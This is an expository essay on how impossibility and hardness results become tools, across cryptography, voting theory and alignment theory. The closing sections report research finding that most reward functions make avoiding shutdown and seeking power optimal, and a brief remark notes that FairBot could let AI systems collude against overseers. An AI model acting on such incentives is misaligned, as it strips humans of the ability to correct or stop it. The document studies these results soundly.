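Nearly every n-bit string is almost incompressible, so n is a good estimate of its time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, Kᵗ. Liu and Pass show that any efficient algorithm that does even slightly better than always answering n would break one-way functions.

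Their equivalence does not prove that either side is true. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) describes a later equivalence that might bring the goal closer. If NP problems are hard in the worst case, then one-way functions exist if and only if it is NP-hard to approximate a variant called distributional Kolmogorov complexity. Proving this NP-hardness would rule out both Heuristica and Pessiland under the same assumption.

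### When random instances are as hard as the worst

A worst-case to average-case reduction turns an algorithm for random instances into one for every instance. There is a simple reduction for discrete logarithms with a fixed prime. Suppose you want the logarithm of 8 from the earlier example, and you have an algorithm that works only on some numbers. You can multiply 8 by a random power of 5, such as 5³, to get 11. If you choose uniformly from all 22 powers, the result is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 22. If the algorithm finds that 11 = 5⁹, then 8 = 5⁹⁻³ = 5⁶. If it fails, you try another power. An algorithm that works on 1 percent of numbers would need about 100 attempts.

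For a given prime, either nearly all discrete logarithms are hard to compute or none are. But this property does not help if the prime is a bad choice.

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved a much broader result about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, made by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some starting vectors. A common task is to find short vectors in a lattice. For example, (17, 5) and (10, 3) generate a lattice that contains the much shorter vector (1, 0), which is three times the first minus five times the second. Finding short vectors is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast method in hundreds of dimensions.

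Ajtai's random problem resembles a knapsack with columns of numbers. Given a table of random numbers modulo q, the task is to find small whole-number multiples of the columns, not all zero, that add up to zero modulo q in every row. He proved that an efficient algorithm for random tables would yield one that finds fairly short vectors in every lattice of the corresponding dimension. The reduction works roughly as follows:

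1. Start with long vectors in the given lattice. They span a box, which you cut into small cells, with q cells along each edge.
2. Pick random lattice points in the box and record the cell that contains each one. If the box is large enough, these positions are almost uniformly random, so they form a random table.
3. Solve the table. This gives a small combination of the points in which the positions of the cells cancel, up to a lattice vector that you can subtract.
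4. What remains is a combination of the points' offsets within their cells. It is a lattice vector, and it is short because the cells are small.
5. Repeat with the shorter vectors until the box is too small for the positions to look random.

The random problem is therefore hard if even one lattice in each large dimension is hard. This is a weaker assumption than the hardness of random instances, but it is still unproven. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish it, because nobody has shown that finding vectors of this approximate length is NP-hard.

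Lattice problems matter in practice because no known quantum algorithm solves them quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on lattice problems from the line of research that Ajtai started. The third uses hash functions. The lattice standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them faster but limits the worst case to lattices with that structure. The reductions also lose too much efficiency to guarantee security at the key sizes in use, so designers choose those sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks require.

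### Turning a hard function into random-looking bits

Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson showed how to build a pseudorandom generator from any function f that is sufficiently hard for small circuits to compute. *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* (Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2016) gives the construction in detail. Each output bit is the value of f on a different selection of seed bits, and any two selections share few bits.

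For a small example, arrange 25 seed bits in a five-by-five grid, and let f take five bits. Each output bit applies f to one bit from each column, chosen by a quadratic curve in arithmetic modulo 5. There are 125 such curves, so the generator turns 25 bits into 125. No two curves meet more than twice.

The proof that this works shows how to use any failure of the generator to compute f. Suppose a small circuit D can distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings:

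1. Replace the output bits with random ones, one at a time, starting from the end. At some point, replacing a single bit noticeably changes how D behaves. D can then help predict that bit from the earlier ones slightly better than a coin toss.
2. Fix all the seed bits that do not affect the predicted bit. This bit is now f(x), where x is the rest of the seed.
3. Each earlier output bit depends on only a few bits of x, so a small table can list all its possible values.
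4. The tables and D together make a small circuit that computes f(x) correctly for slightly more than half of all x.

If no small circuit can do this, D cannot exist. A function that is hard on only a few inputs is not enough, but one can first encode it as a related function that is hard on almost half of its inputs.

Nisan and Wigderson wanted to remove randomness from algorithms. One can run a randomized algorithm on a pseudorandom generator's output for every seed and take the majority answer. According to Impagliazzo, if some function computable in exponential time is hard even for exponentially large circuits, every efficient randomized algorithm has an efficient deterministic equivalent. For this purpose, the generator may take longer to run than the algorithm it has to fool. A cryptographic generator has to be fast and still fool an attacker with far more time, which requires one-way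 functions.

### The natural-proofs barrier as a way to learn

Pseudorandomness also helps explain why hardness is so difficult to prove. In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that most proofs showing that small circuits of some kind cannot compute a certain function contain an efficient test that reads a function's complete table of values. The test rejects every function that the circuits can compute but accepts a good share of all functions. Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural.

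The test could also be used to break pseudorandom generators. If circuits of the relevant kind could compute a strong generator, its outputs would be tables of functions with small circuits. The test would reject these tables but accept many random ones, so it would distinguish the generator's outputs from random tables. A natural proof can therefore succeed only for circuits too weak to compute such generators. If one-way functions are as hard to invert as most researchers believe, no natural proof can show that general circuits need to be large to solve NP problems.

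Carmosino and colleagues turned this barrier into a method for learning. The learner can ask for the value of an unknown function f at any input, and has to produce a circuit that agrees with f on almost all inputs. Suppose f has a small circuit of a kind for which a natural proof exists:

1. Treat f as if it were hard, and use an encoded version of it in Nisan and Wigderson's generator.
2. Since f is easy, each output of the generator is the table of a function that also has a small circuit. The test from the natural proof rejects these outputs but accepts many random tables.
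3. The test therefore distinguishes the outputs from random strings. Nisan and Wigderson's proof converts it into a circuit that computes the encoded function on slightly more than half of its inputs.
4. Decode this circuit to get one that computes f on almost all inputs.

Carmosino and colleagues call this a "play-to-lose" argument because they choose a generator they know will fail. Razborov and Rudich had used the same kind of test to break a generator built from a supposedly one-way function, and the resulting algorithm inverted that function. In their proof, such an algorithm contradicts the assumption that cryptography is secure, while in learning it is the goal. The barrier remains, since the method applies only to circuits too weak for cryptography.

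The method gave the first learning algorithm for constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates, plus gates that count their inputs modulo a fixed prime. It runs in time n raised to a power of log n, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. A stronger lower bound would give a faster learner, because the generator could produce shorter outputs and still fail the test.

The circuits must be powerful enough to run Nisan and Wigderson's construction, so the method does not work directly without the counting gates. The learner must also be able to choose which inputs to query, and its accuracy is guaranteed only for uniformly random inputs. Karchmer (2023), in *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs*, looks for ways to relax these limits. Still, the method applies to a class of proofs, unlike the algorithm that finds errors in parity circuits, which came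 from one proof.

### Unobfuscatable functions in zero-knowledge proofs

An obfuscator would rewrite a program so that it behaves the same but its code reveals nothing beyond what you could learn by running it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, no obfuscator works for every program. They constructed a family of functions, each with a secret k. Nobody can efficiently find k by evaluating the function on inputs they choose, but anyone with a program that computes the function can extract k from it, however scrambled the code is.

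In a simplified version, the function returns a hidden value β on a hidden input α. If its input is a program, it runs that program on α and reveals k if the result is β. Someone who can only query the function would have to find a program that turns α into β without knowing either value. Someone who has the function's code already has such a program, and can learn k by running the code on itself, which is the diagonal step again. The full construction is more complicated because the code may be too long to serve as its own input.

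*From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique* (Bitansky and Paneth, 2012) uses these functions to build a zero-knowledge proof, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The standard way to show that nothing else leaks is to describe a simulator, a program that can produce a convincing conversation with any verifier without being given a proof of the statement. If the simulator could have produced the conversation, the verifier cannot have learned anything else from it.

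Bitansky and Paneth want the proof to remain convincing even if a dishonest prover can repeatedly reset the verifier to an earlier state, as can happen when the verifier is a smart card or a virtual machine. This requirement seems to conflict with zero knowledge, because many simulators work by rewinding the verifier and trying again. A prover that can reset the verifier could use the same method to prove false statements.

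The simulator does have one advantage over the dishonest prover, which is that it has the verifier's code. Barak had already used this advantage in 2001, but his technique needed heavier machinery. Bitansky and Paneth use unobfuscatable functions, for which having the code makes all the difference:

1. The verifier chooses one of the functions and commits to its secret k, without revealing it.
2. The prover learns the function's value at one input of its choice. A secure protocol hides the input from the verifier and k from the prover.
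3. The prover shows that either the statement is true or it knows k, without revealing which.

An honest prover completes step 3 using its knowledge of why the statement is true. A dishonest prover can reset the verifier and collect more values, but these do not reveal k. The simulator uses the verifier's code to make a program that computes the function, extracts k from that program, and uses k to complete step 3 without knowing why the statement is true.

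The theorem of Barak and colleagues remains true, and the protocol depends on it. If someone could obfuscate these functions, the extraction in the simulator's last step would fail. Bitansky and Paneth also prove a converse by turning any resettable proof system of a suitable type into a family of unobfuscatable functions. Each function acts as the verifier and outputs a secret bit if the user convinces it. Someone who can only query the function can do no better than a dishonest prover, but someone with its code can run the simulator and get the bit.

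The simulator's program may not match the function perfectly, because a dishonest verifier can refuse to answer on some inputs. The protocol therefore needs functions whose secret can be extracted even from an approximately correct program. Bitansky and Paneth (2015) later proved an impossibility result for obfuscators that preserve a program's behaviour only approximately, settling a question Barak and colleagues had left open. They used this stronger result to simplify their protocols and reduce the assumptions behind them.

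## Failed conversions and the conditions for a successful one

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption system based on the knapsack problem, the NP-hard task of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. Four years later Adi Shamir broke the system without solving the general problem.

### An easy problem in disguise

The receiver publishes a list of numbers. To send a string of bits, the sender adds up the numbers whose positions hold a 1 and transmits only the total. An eavesdropper then has to solve a knapsack problem, but so does the receiver, as Odlyzko points out in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*. Merkle and Hellman therefore started with an easy list, in which each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, and disguised it.

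Suppose the secret list is 2, 5, 9, 20. If the total is 31, it must include the 20, because the other numbers add up to only 16. That leaves 11, which must include the 9, and then the 2. To disguise the list, the receiver multiplies each number by 7 and keeps the remainder modulo 41:

| Secret number | 2 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times 7 | 14 | 35 | 63 | 140 |
| Public number (modulo 41) | 14 | 35 | 22 | 17 |

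To send 1011, the sender transmits 14 + 22 + 17 = 53. The receiver knows that multiplying by 6 undoes the disguise, because 7 × 6 = 42, which is 1 modulo 41. Since 53 × 6 is 31 modulo 41, the receiver can use the easy list to recover 1011. The real system used about 100 numbers of about 200 bits each, and also shuffled them.

The disguise leaves a pattern that an attacker can exploit. Undoing the disguise for the first two public numbers gives 14 × 6 = 2 × 41 + 2 and 35 × 6 = 5 × 41 + 5. The remainders are small, so the fractions 2/14 and 5/35 are both close to 6/41. An attacker knows only the denominators, 14 and 35, but can search for numerators that make the fractions nearly equal. In a full-size system, the fractions agree so closely that usually only one set of numerators fits. Shamir noticed that an existing algorithm by Hendrik Lenstra could find that set in polynomial time.

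The attacker then needs only a fraction close enough to 6/41, such as 5/34. Multiplying the public numbers by 5 modulo 34 gives 2, 5, 8 and 17, another easy list. The message becomes 53 × 5, which is 27 modulo 34. Since 27 = 17 + 8 + 2, the attacker also reads 1011, without learning the numbers 7 and 41.

In an earlier report, *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)*, Shamir argued that, under certain assumptions, finding the hidden trapdoor in such a list is as hard as solving knapsack problems in general. Even a proof of this would not have made the system secure, because an attacker can use a different trapdoor from the designer's.

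There had been warnings that the cipher was weak. In the example, 53 is odd and the only odd public numbers are 35 and 17, so exactly one of the second and fourth bits must be 1. Nobody turned this leak into an attack, but a good cipher should reveal nothing about the message. Gilles Brassard had also shown, in essence, that breaking a cryptosystem cannot be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which would surprise most complexity theorists. The hardness of the general problem was thus unlikely to carry over to the disguised lists.

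Ernest Brickell also broke the version that disguised the list several times. Other attacks solved many knapsack problems directly, without undoing the disguise, as long as the numbers in the list were large enough. Odlyzko listed a system by Benny Chor and Ronald Rivest as still unbroken, but Serge Vaudenay broke it in 1997, according to *Knapsack cryptosystems built on NP-hard instance* (2008).

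### The extra points in SIDH

Supersingular Isogeny Diffie–Hellman (SIDH) is a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011 to resist quantum computers. It uses elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding them, and isogenies, which are maps between curves that respect this addition. Alice and Bob start from the same public curve. Each applies a secret isogeny and publishes the resulting curve. Each then applies a matching isogeny to the other's curve, and both reach essentially the same curve, which gives them their shared key.

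However, Bob defines his isogeny by points on the starting curve, and he needs to know where those points end up on Alice's curve. Alice therefore also publishes where her isogeny sends certain points, and Bob does the same for her. Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH (Preliminary Version)*, used this extra information to recover Bob's key. Their attack does not solve the more basic problem of finding an isogeny from the two curves alone, as Onuki (小貫, 2022) notes in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*.

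The attacker guesses the first few base-3 digits of Bob's key and uses the published points to test the guess. The test glues two curves together into a two-dimensional object, then follows a chain of maps from it. If the guess is right, a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani guarantees that the last object in the chain splits into two curves. A wrong guess should almost never produce this split, so the attacker can confirm a few digits and move on to the next.

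This makes an enormous search manageable. In the largest version that Castryck and Decru attacked, the key has 239 base-3 digits. Their program found it in 20.6 hours on one processor core and spent about 14 of those hours on the first six digits, which it had to guess all at once.

SIKE, an encryption scheme based on SIDH, advanced to the fourth round of the US government's competition for post-quantum standards on July 5, 2022, less than a month before the attack appeared. According to *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023), slides by Castryck and Decru, the best general attacks had needed a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of the prime p, or the sixth root on a quantum computer. For SIKE's smallest proposed version, the fourth root is more than 10³². The new attack, based on mathematics published 25 years earlier, took 62 minutes.

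### Voting rules that are hard to manipulate

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that under any voting rule with at least three possible winners, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, unless a single voter decides every outcome. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, hoped to limit such misreporting with a second negative result, this time about computational hardness. If it is NP-hard to find a false ballot that benefits the voter, voters may have to vote honestly.

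Many familiar voting rules lack this protection. In a Borda count with three candidates, each ballot gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second. Suppose the other voters have given A 5 points, B 6 and C 1, and that B wins ties. The last voter prefers A to B and B to C. If that voter ranks them honestly, A and B tie at 7 points, so B wins.

Bartholdi and colleagues describe a greedy method for this voter. It puts the favourite, A, in first place and then fills each lower place with any candidate who can take it without beating A. B cannot take second place, so C does, and the ballot A, C, B makes A win by 7 points to 6. For Borda, plurality and several other rules, this method always finds a ballot that elects the favourite if one exists.

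Filling in the ballot one place at a time fails as a way to manipulate a rule called second-order Copeland. This rule scores candidates by their wins minus their losses in head-to-head contests. It breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each candidate has beaten, much as chess federations do. The method fails because moving one candidate up the ballot can help a rival who beat that candidate. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating this rule is NP-hard, although counting the votes is quick.

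Bartholdi and colleagues' proof translates logic puzzles into elections that nobody would hold. A puzzle with three true-or-false variables, which you could solve by trying eight combinations, becomes an election with 132 candidates and more than 17,000 voters. In an election with five candidates, a manipulator can try all 120 possible ballots. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged that they had proved only worst-case hardness and that good shortcuts might exist. They would have preferred a rule that was reliably hard to manipulate, as in cryptography, but thought such a proof was beyond the complexity theory of the time.

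### How often manipulation is easy

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, give a shortcut that works with any voting rule. It assumes that the manipulator knows the other votes:

1. Pick any ballot and work out who would win. Call this candidate X.
2. For each other candidate Y, work out who would win if you ranked Y first and X last.
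3. Stop when the winner changes.

In the Borda example, this takes two counts. The honest ballot elects B, and ranking A first and B last elects A.

The method is certain to find every candidate the manipulator can elect if the election meets two conditions. There must be exactly two such candidates, and for any two candidates X and Y, if Y can win at all, ranking Y first and X last must stop X from winning. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that most manipulable elections meet both conditions, because a higher ranking should help a candidate and three-way near-ties are much rarer than two-way ones. Their experiments with common voting rules support this. If 90 percent of manipulable elections meet the conditions, at most 10 percent can be hard for this method.

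A footnote in their paper describes a voting rule that is always hard to manipulate. The rule counts a ballot only if it contains the solution to a difficult factoring problem, so honest voters would have to solve the problem too.

Other researchers asked what share of elections can be manipulated if every voter picks a ranking uniformly at random. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) proved a lower bound on that share for three candidates. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) proved one for four or more candidates under neutral rules, which treat all candidates alike. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removed that restriction.

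In the table, n is the number of voters, m is the number of candidates, and C and C′ are positive constants. ε is roughly the share of elections whose outcome you would have to change to make the rule impossible to manipulate, though its definition varies slightly between the papers.

| Result | Candidates | Rules | Share of elections that some voter can manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | all | at least Cε⁶/n |
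| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | neutral | at least C′ε²/n |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | neutral | at least ε²/(10⁴n³m³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | all | at least ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶) |

None of these bounds shrinks exponentially as the election grows. For four or more candidates, a manipulator can succeed with at least inverse-polynomial probability by randomly reordering four neighbouring candidates on a random voter's ballot, so no clever search is needed. Mossel and Rácz conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

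The bounds are almost uninformative for an election of ordinary size. With 100 voters and four candidates, Mossel and Rácz guarantee only that the manipulable share exceeds a number smaller than 10⁻²⁷². They say their bound is not tight and that they cared only about its polynomial form. Real votes are also not uniformly random, and Friedgut and colleagues note that perhaps only a few voters can manipulate efficiently. Conitzer and Sandholm's method is therefore better evidence that manipulation is easy in practice.

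Some rules do seem to resist manipulation. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next choice. It is NP-hard to manipulate, and *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026) cites research that found few manipulable elections in most settings. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information about the other votes. The networks learned to manipulate Borda fairly easily but had trouble with instant runoff.

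NP-hardness cannot explain this difficulty, because the elections had at most six candidates and therefore at most 720 possible ballots to try. A more likely explanation is a lack of information, which Bartholdi and colleagues had deliberately ruled out by assuming that the manipulator knows every vote.

### Six conditions

A successful conversion has to use the theorem rather than evade it, and one can check this by asking whether the design would still work if the theorem were false. FairBot uses Löb's theorem, because the argument that two FairBots cooperate fails in a logic without it. The Forest Service's vote on its land-use plans evades Arrow's theorem, because it would work just as well if the theorem were false. In the knapsack system, no argument showed that the NP-hardness of the general problem made the disguised lists secure.

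The proof must also contain a step that someone can extract and use. Trying to write that step down as a procedure will show whether it exists. Shannon's proof that most functions need large circuits contains no such procedure. The standard proof that the knapsack problem is NP-hard does contain one, which turns other hard problems into lists of numbers, but it provides no private shortcut for the receiver of an encrypted message, so Merkle and Hellman had to get their lists another way.

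A limit is useful only if it falls on the party you want to limit. You can check this by considering how it affects everyone involved, including the honest participants. An undisguised knapsack stops the receiver as well as the eavesdropper, and the ballot with a factoring problem stops honest voters. A design based on Löb's theorem instead needs a claim that its builder can make true. The test is whether proving the claim would make it true, as it does for FairBot's cooperation but not for the strength of a bridge.

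The result also has to hold on the instances that occur in practice. Cryptographers can choose instances that they believe to be hard on average, while election organisers have to take whatever ballots the voters submit. A fast algorithm that works on typical instances, such as Shamir's or Conitzer and Sandholm's, shows that this condition is not met. Failing to find such an algorithm is much weaker evidence that it is met.

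Putting real sizes into a design's bounds shows whether it is computationally practical. With a 2,048-bit prime, Diffie and Hellman's key exchange needs at most about 4,000 multiplications to compute each power. Nobody has calculated how long DupocBot's proof search must be to guarantee that two copies cooperate. This check is needed whenever a theorem holds only for "sufficiently large" sizes, whether the theorem supports a design or, like the bounds on voting, counts against one.

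The remaining danger is that the tool serves an opponent equally well. A designer can test for this by assuming the opponent has everything the design makes public and every algorithm the honest parties use. The extra points in SIDH that helped Bob complete the exchange also helped an attacker find his key. A voting rule has to be quick to count, so a manipulator can quickly count hypothetical ballots, which is all that Conitzer and Sandholm's method requires. FairBot may disadvantage overseers who do not want AI systems to collude.

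| Condition | FairBot | Reflective oracles | Key exchange (Diffie–Hellman) | Knapsack system | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the theorem | Yes, Löb's theorem | Partly: random answers escape Turing's argument but keep its fixed-point equation | Uses a conjecture, since no theorem is available | No, NP-hardness does not cover the disguised lists | Yes, the NP-hardness of manipulation |
| Usable step | Yes, from □P → P to P | Yes, a fixed point from Kakutani's theorem | Yes, powers are easy and logarithms seem hard | No, the hardness proof gives the receiver no shortcut | Yes, but it produces artificial elections |
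| Right party limited, or claim made true | Yes, the code makes the claim true | Yes, the answers and the programs' behaviour support each other | Yes, the eavesdropper | No, the eavesdropper can decrypt too | Only in the worst case |
| Holds on real instances | Only if the opponent's code is open to proof | Yes, for every program that uses the oracle | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No | Often not |
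| Affordable | Unclear, because the threshold is unknown | No, programs can only approximate the oracle | Yes | Yes | Yes, counting is quick |
| No equal help to an opponent | Safe from exploitation, but open to collusion | All players share the oracle, and none can gain by deviating | Yes, if users can verify whose number they have | No, an attacker decrypts about as fast as the owner | No, a manipulator can count too |

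Doing well on one condition does not make up for failing another. The knapsack system could run more than 100 times faster than RSA, the best-known system based on factoring, and this speed was much of its appeal.

In June 2022, the version of SIDH used in SIKE would probably have passed all six checks. It was practical to use, and the best known attacks on it were far too slow. Researchers had already used the extra points to attack versions with unbalanced parameters, but that attack did not work on SIKE's parameters. The judgments about real instances and about opponents depend on which attacks people have thought of, so they can change suddenly for a design that relies on conjectured hardness. FairBot's protection from exploitation is a theorem, so it holds against any opponent as long as the proof system is sound.

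## Alignment results whose mechanism is already in use

Some negative results in alignment theory depend on a mechanism that a working method also uses. One concerns learning what people want by watching them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each step. A reward function sets these numbers, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Writing a good reward function for a complicated task is hard, so researchers often try to infer one from an expert's behaviour. But different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour, and no amount of watching can then tell them apart.

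### Two states and three reward functions

Suppose a person is in state A or state B, and at each step either stays or moves to the other state. Staying in A gives a reward of 1, staying in B gives 3, and moving gives 0. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ = 1/2. Staying in A forever is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Moving to B and staying there is worth 0 + 3/2 + 3/4 + … = 3, so the best policy is to go to B and stay.

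We now give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. The table shows the original rewards and the effect of two choices of Φ. The number in brackets is the total the person gets by taking the action once and then following the best policy.

| Action | Original reward | Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 8 | Φ(A) = 3, Φ(B) = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
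| **Stay in A** | 1 (2.5) | 1 (2.5) | −0.5 (−0.5) |
| **Move from A to B** | 0 (3) | 4 (3) | 0 (0) |
| **Stay in B** | 3 (6) | −1 (−2) | 0 (0) |
| **Move from B to A** | 0 (1.5) | −8 (−6.5) | −4.5 (−4.5) |

Under all three reward functions, moving to B beats staying in A by 0.5, and staying in B beats leaving by 4.5. An observer sees the same behaviour each time, but the motives are very different. With the original rewards, B is pleasant. With potentials of 0 and 8, every step spent in B carries a penalty of 1. The person goes there for a one-off reward of 4 and stays because leaving carries a penalty of 8.

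The behaviour is the same because the added terms cancel. A step from s to s′ adds γΦ(s′), and the next step, which starts at s′, subtracts the same amount after discounting. Over an endless path, only −Φ of the starting state is left, so all courses of action that start in A lose the same amount, Φ(A), and their ranking does not change.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains given unlimited data of several kinds. An expert who always acts optimally reveals only which actions are best. An expert who makes mistakes, and makes worse ones less often, also reveals how much better one action is than another. But these differences are the same under all three reward functions in the table, so this expert's behaviour cannot distinguish them either.

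The difference would matter if the person became more patient. With γ = 0.9, someone with the original rewards still goes to B, but someone with the rewards in the middle column stays in A. Staying is worth 10, while the best alternative is to move, collect the payment of 4 and come straight back, which is worth 4.9.

### Shaping a reward without changing the goal

Learning by trial and error is slow when the reward comes only at the end of a long task, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. This is called reward shaping, and it can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

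Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a small example of the problem. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Going back and forth therefore gains 1 each time, and without discounting, an agent that does this forever collects more reward than it could by going to the goal.

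The solution is to use potentials. If the states along the path have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. Going forward and back therefore gives a total of −2, the same as before the designer added anything.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved a converse impossibility result. Any change to the rewards other than this shaping, or multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the environment.

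The last column of the table shows how much shaping can help. Its potentials are the highest totals the person can achieve from each state under the original rewards. Every right action then earns 0 and every mistake brings an immediate penalty, so an agent can learn the best policy without looking ahead. A designer who knew these totals would have nothing left to learn, but an estimate can be enough. Ng and his co-authors tested a grid on which each step has a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80 percent of the time, and otherwise goes in a random direction. They estimated the total from each square as minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which gives −12.5 for a square ten steps away. Potentials like these substantially reduced learning time.

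Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that for several learning algorithms, adding such rewards has the same effect as using the potentials as the agent's first guess at the value of each state. A bad guess may slow the agent down, but it doesn't change the agent's goal.

Here the useful method came first. Ng and colleagues published their theorem in 1999, and Skalse and colleagues credit and extend it in their analysis of ambiguity more than twenty years later. Skalse and colleagues treat both results as questions about the same set of changes to a reward function. They ask which changes cannot be detected from the data and which changes an application can tolerate, and they do not describe either result as a reuse of the other. A designer who only wants an optimal policy for the two-state example can use any of its three reward functions.

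### Ambiguity that does not cancel

Potentials are a fairly harmless source of ambiguity, because they preserve the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount. A more dangerous source is that different rewards for an action's outcomes can have the same average. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as 10 for the first and −8 for the second, so the expert's choices are the same under both. If the designer then uses the learned reward function where the first outcome happens 90 percent of the time, the action is worth 1 under one reward function and 8.2 under the other.

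Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can fit the data from one environment perfectly and still give an action any average reward in a new environment, if the action's outcome probabilities differ between the two. Designers face this risk when they learn a reward function in a simulation that differs slightly from the real world. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

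Preference data can avoid both kinds of ambiguity. If people compare short stretches of behaviour, and their chance of choosing the worse one follows a particular formula, then unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every step that can happen. The mistakes are essential because their frequency shows how much better one stretch is than the other. Perfect comparisons would show only the order, which isn't enough to predict choices that involve chance. For example, three outcomes worth 1, 2 and 10 have the same order as three worth 1, 9 and 10, but a coin toss between the worst and the best is better than a certain middle outcome in the first case and worse in the second. The method's weakness is that it relies on the formula, and Skalse and colleagues doubt that real people fit such models perfectly.

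### Why most goals favour keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a different negative result, that in certain environments most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid being shut down.

Take an agent at a fork. If it goes left, it is shut down for good. If it goes right, it can settle in either of two rooms. The agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only the place where it ends up matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two rooms:

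| Shutdown | First room | Second room | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |

The proof pairs each reward function that favours left with one that favours right by swapping the rewards of shutdown and the first room. This swap turns the first row into the third and the second row into the fourth. Each reward function that favours left has a different partner, so at least as many reward functions favour right as left. The last two rows have no partner that favours left, because the second room is an extra option. The argument works whenever the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one and the two sets don't overlap with the rest of the environment in ways that prevent the swap from working.

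Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging the best achievable reward over many reward functions. If each place has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only one place gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two places gets 2/3 on average, because it takes the better one.

Some reward functions do make shutdown optimal, so the theorem is not strictly an impossibility result. It counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, while designers choose theirs deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their results cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such an agent would take power away from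 people.

### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

Because options are useful for most goals, an agent with almost any goal has reason to keep its options. For the same reason, an assistant that does not know what a person wants can help by giving that person more options.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) builds an assistant on this principle. It uses empowerment, a measure introduced in 2005 of how much a person's actions can affect where they end up. If every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach, so eight reachable states give 3 bits. Outcomes that depend on chance do not count as control. In general, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the final state, or how much the actions can reveal about that state.

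The assistant learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = R_original + c × (the person's empowerment),

where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts. One of Du and colleagues' illustrations has four doors. The first is too small for the person, and the last leads to the same place as the third. Opening the second and third doors increases the person's empowerment, while opening the other two as well would add nothing.

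Du and colleagues tested the assistant in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trapped a person trying to reach a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know the goal. They compared it with assistants that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements, running 100 trials with random goals in each setting. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal, followed by the average number of steps in the successful trials.

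| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
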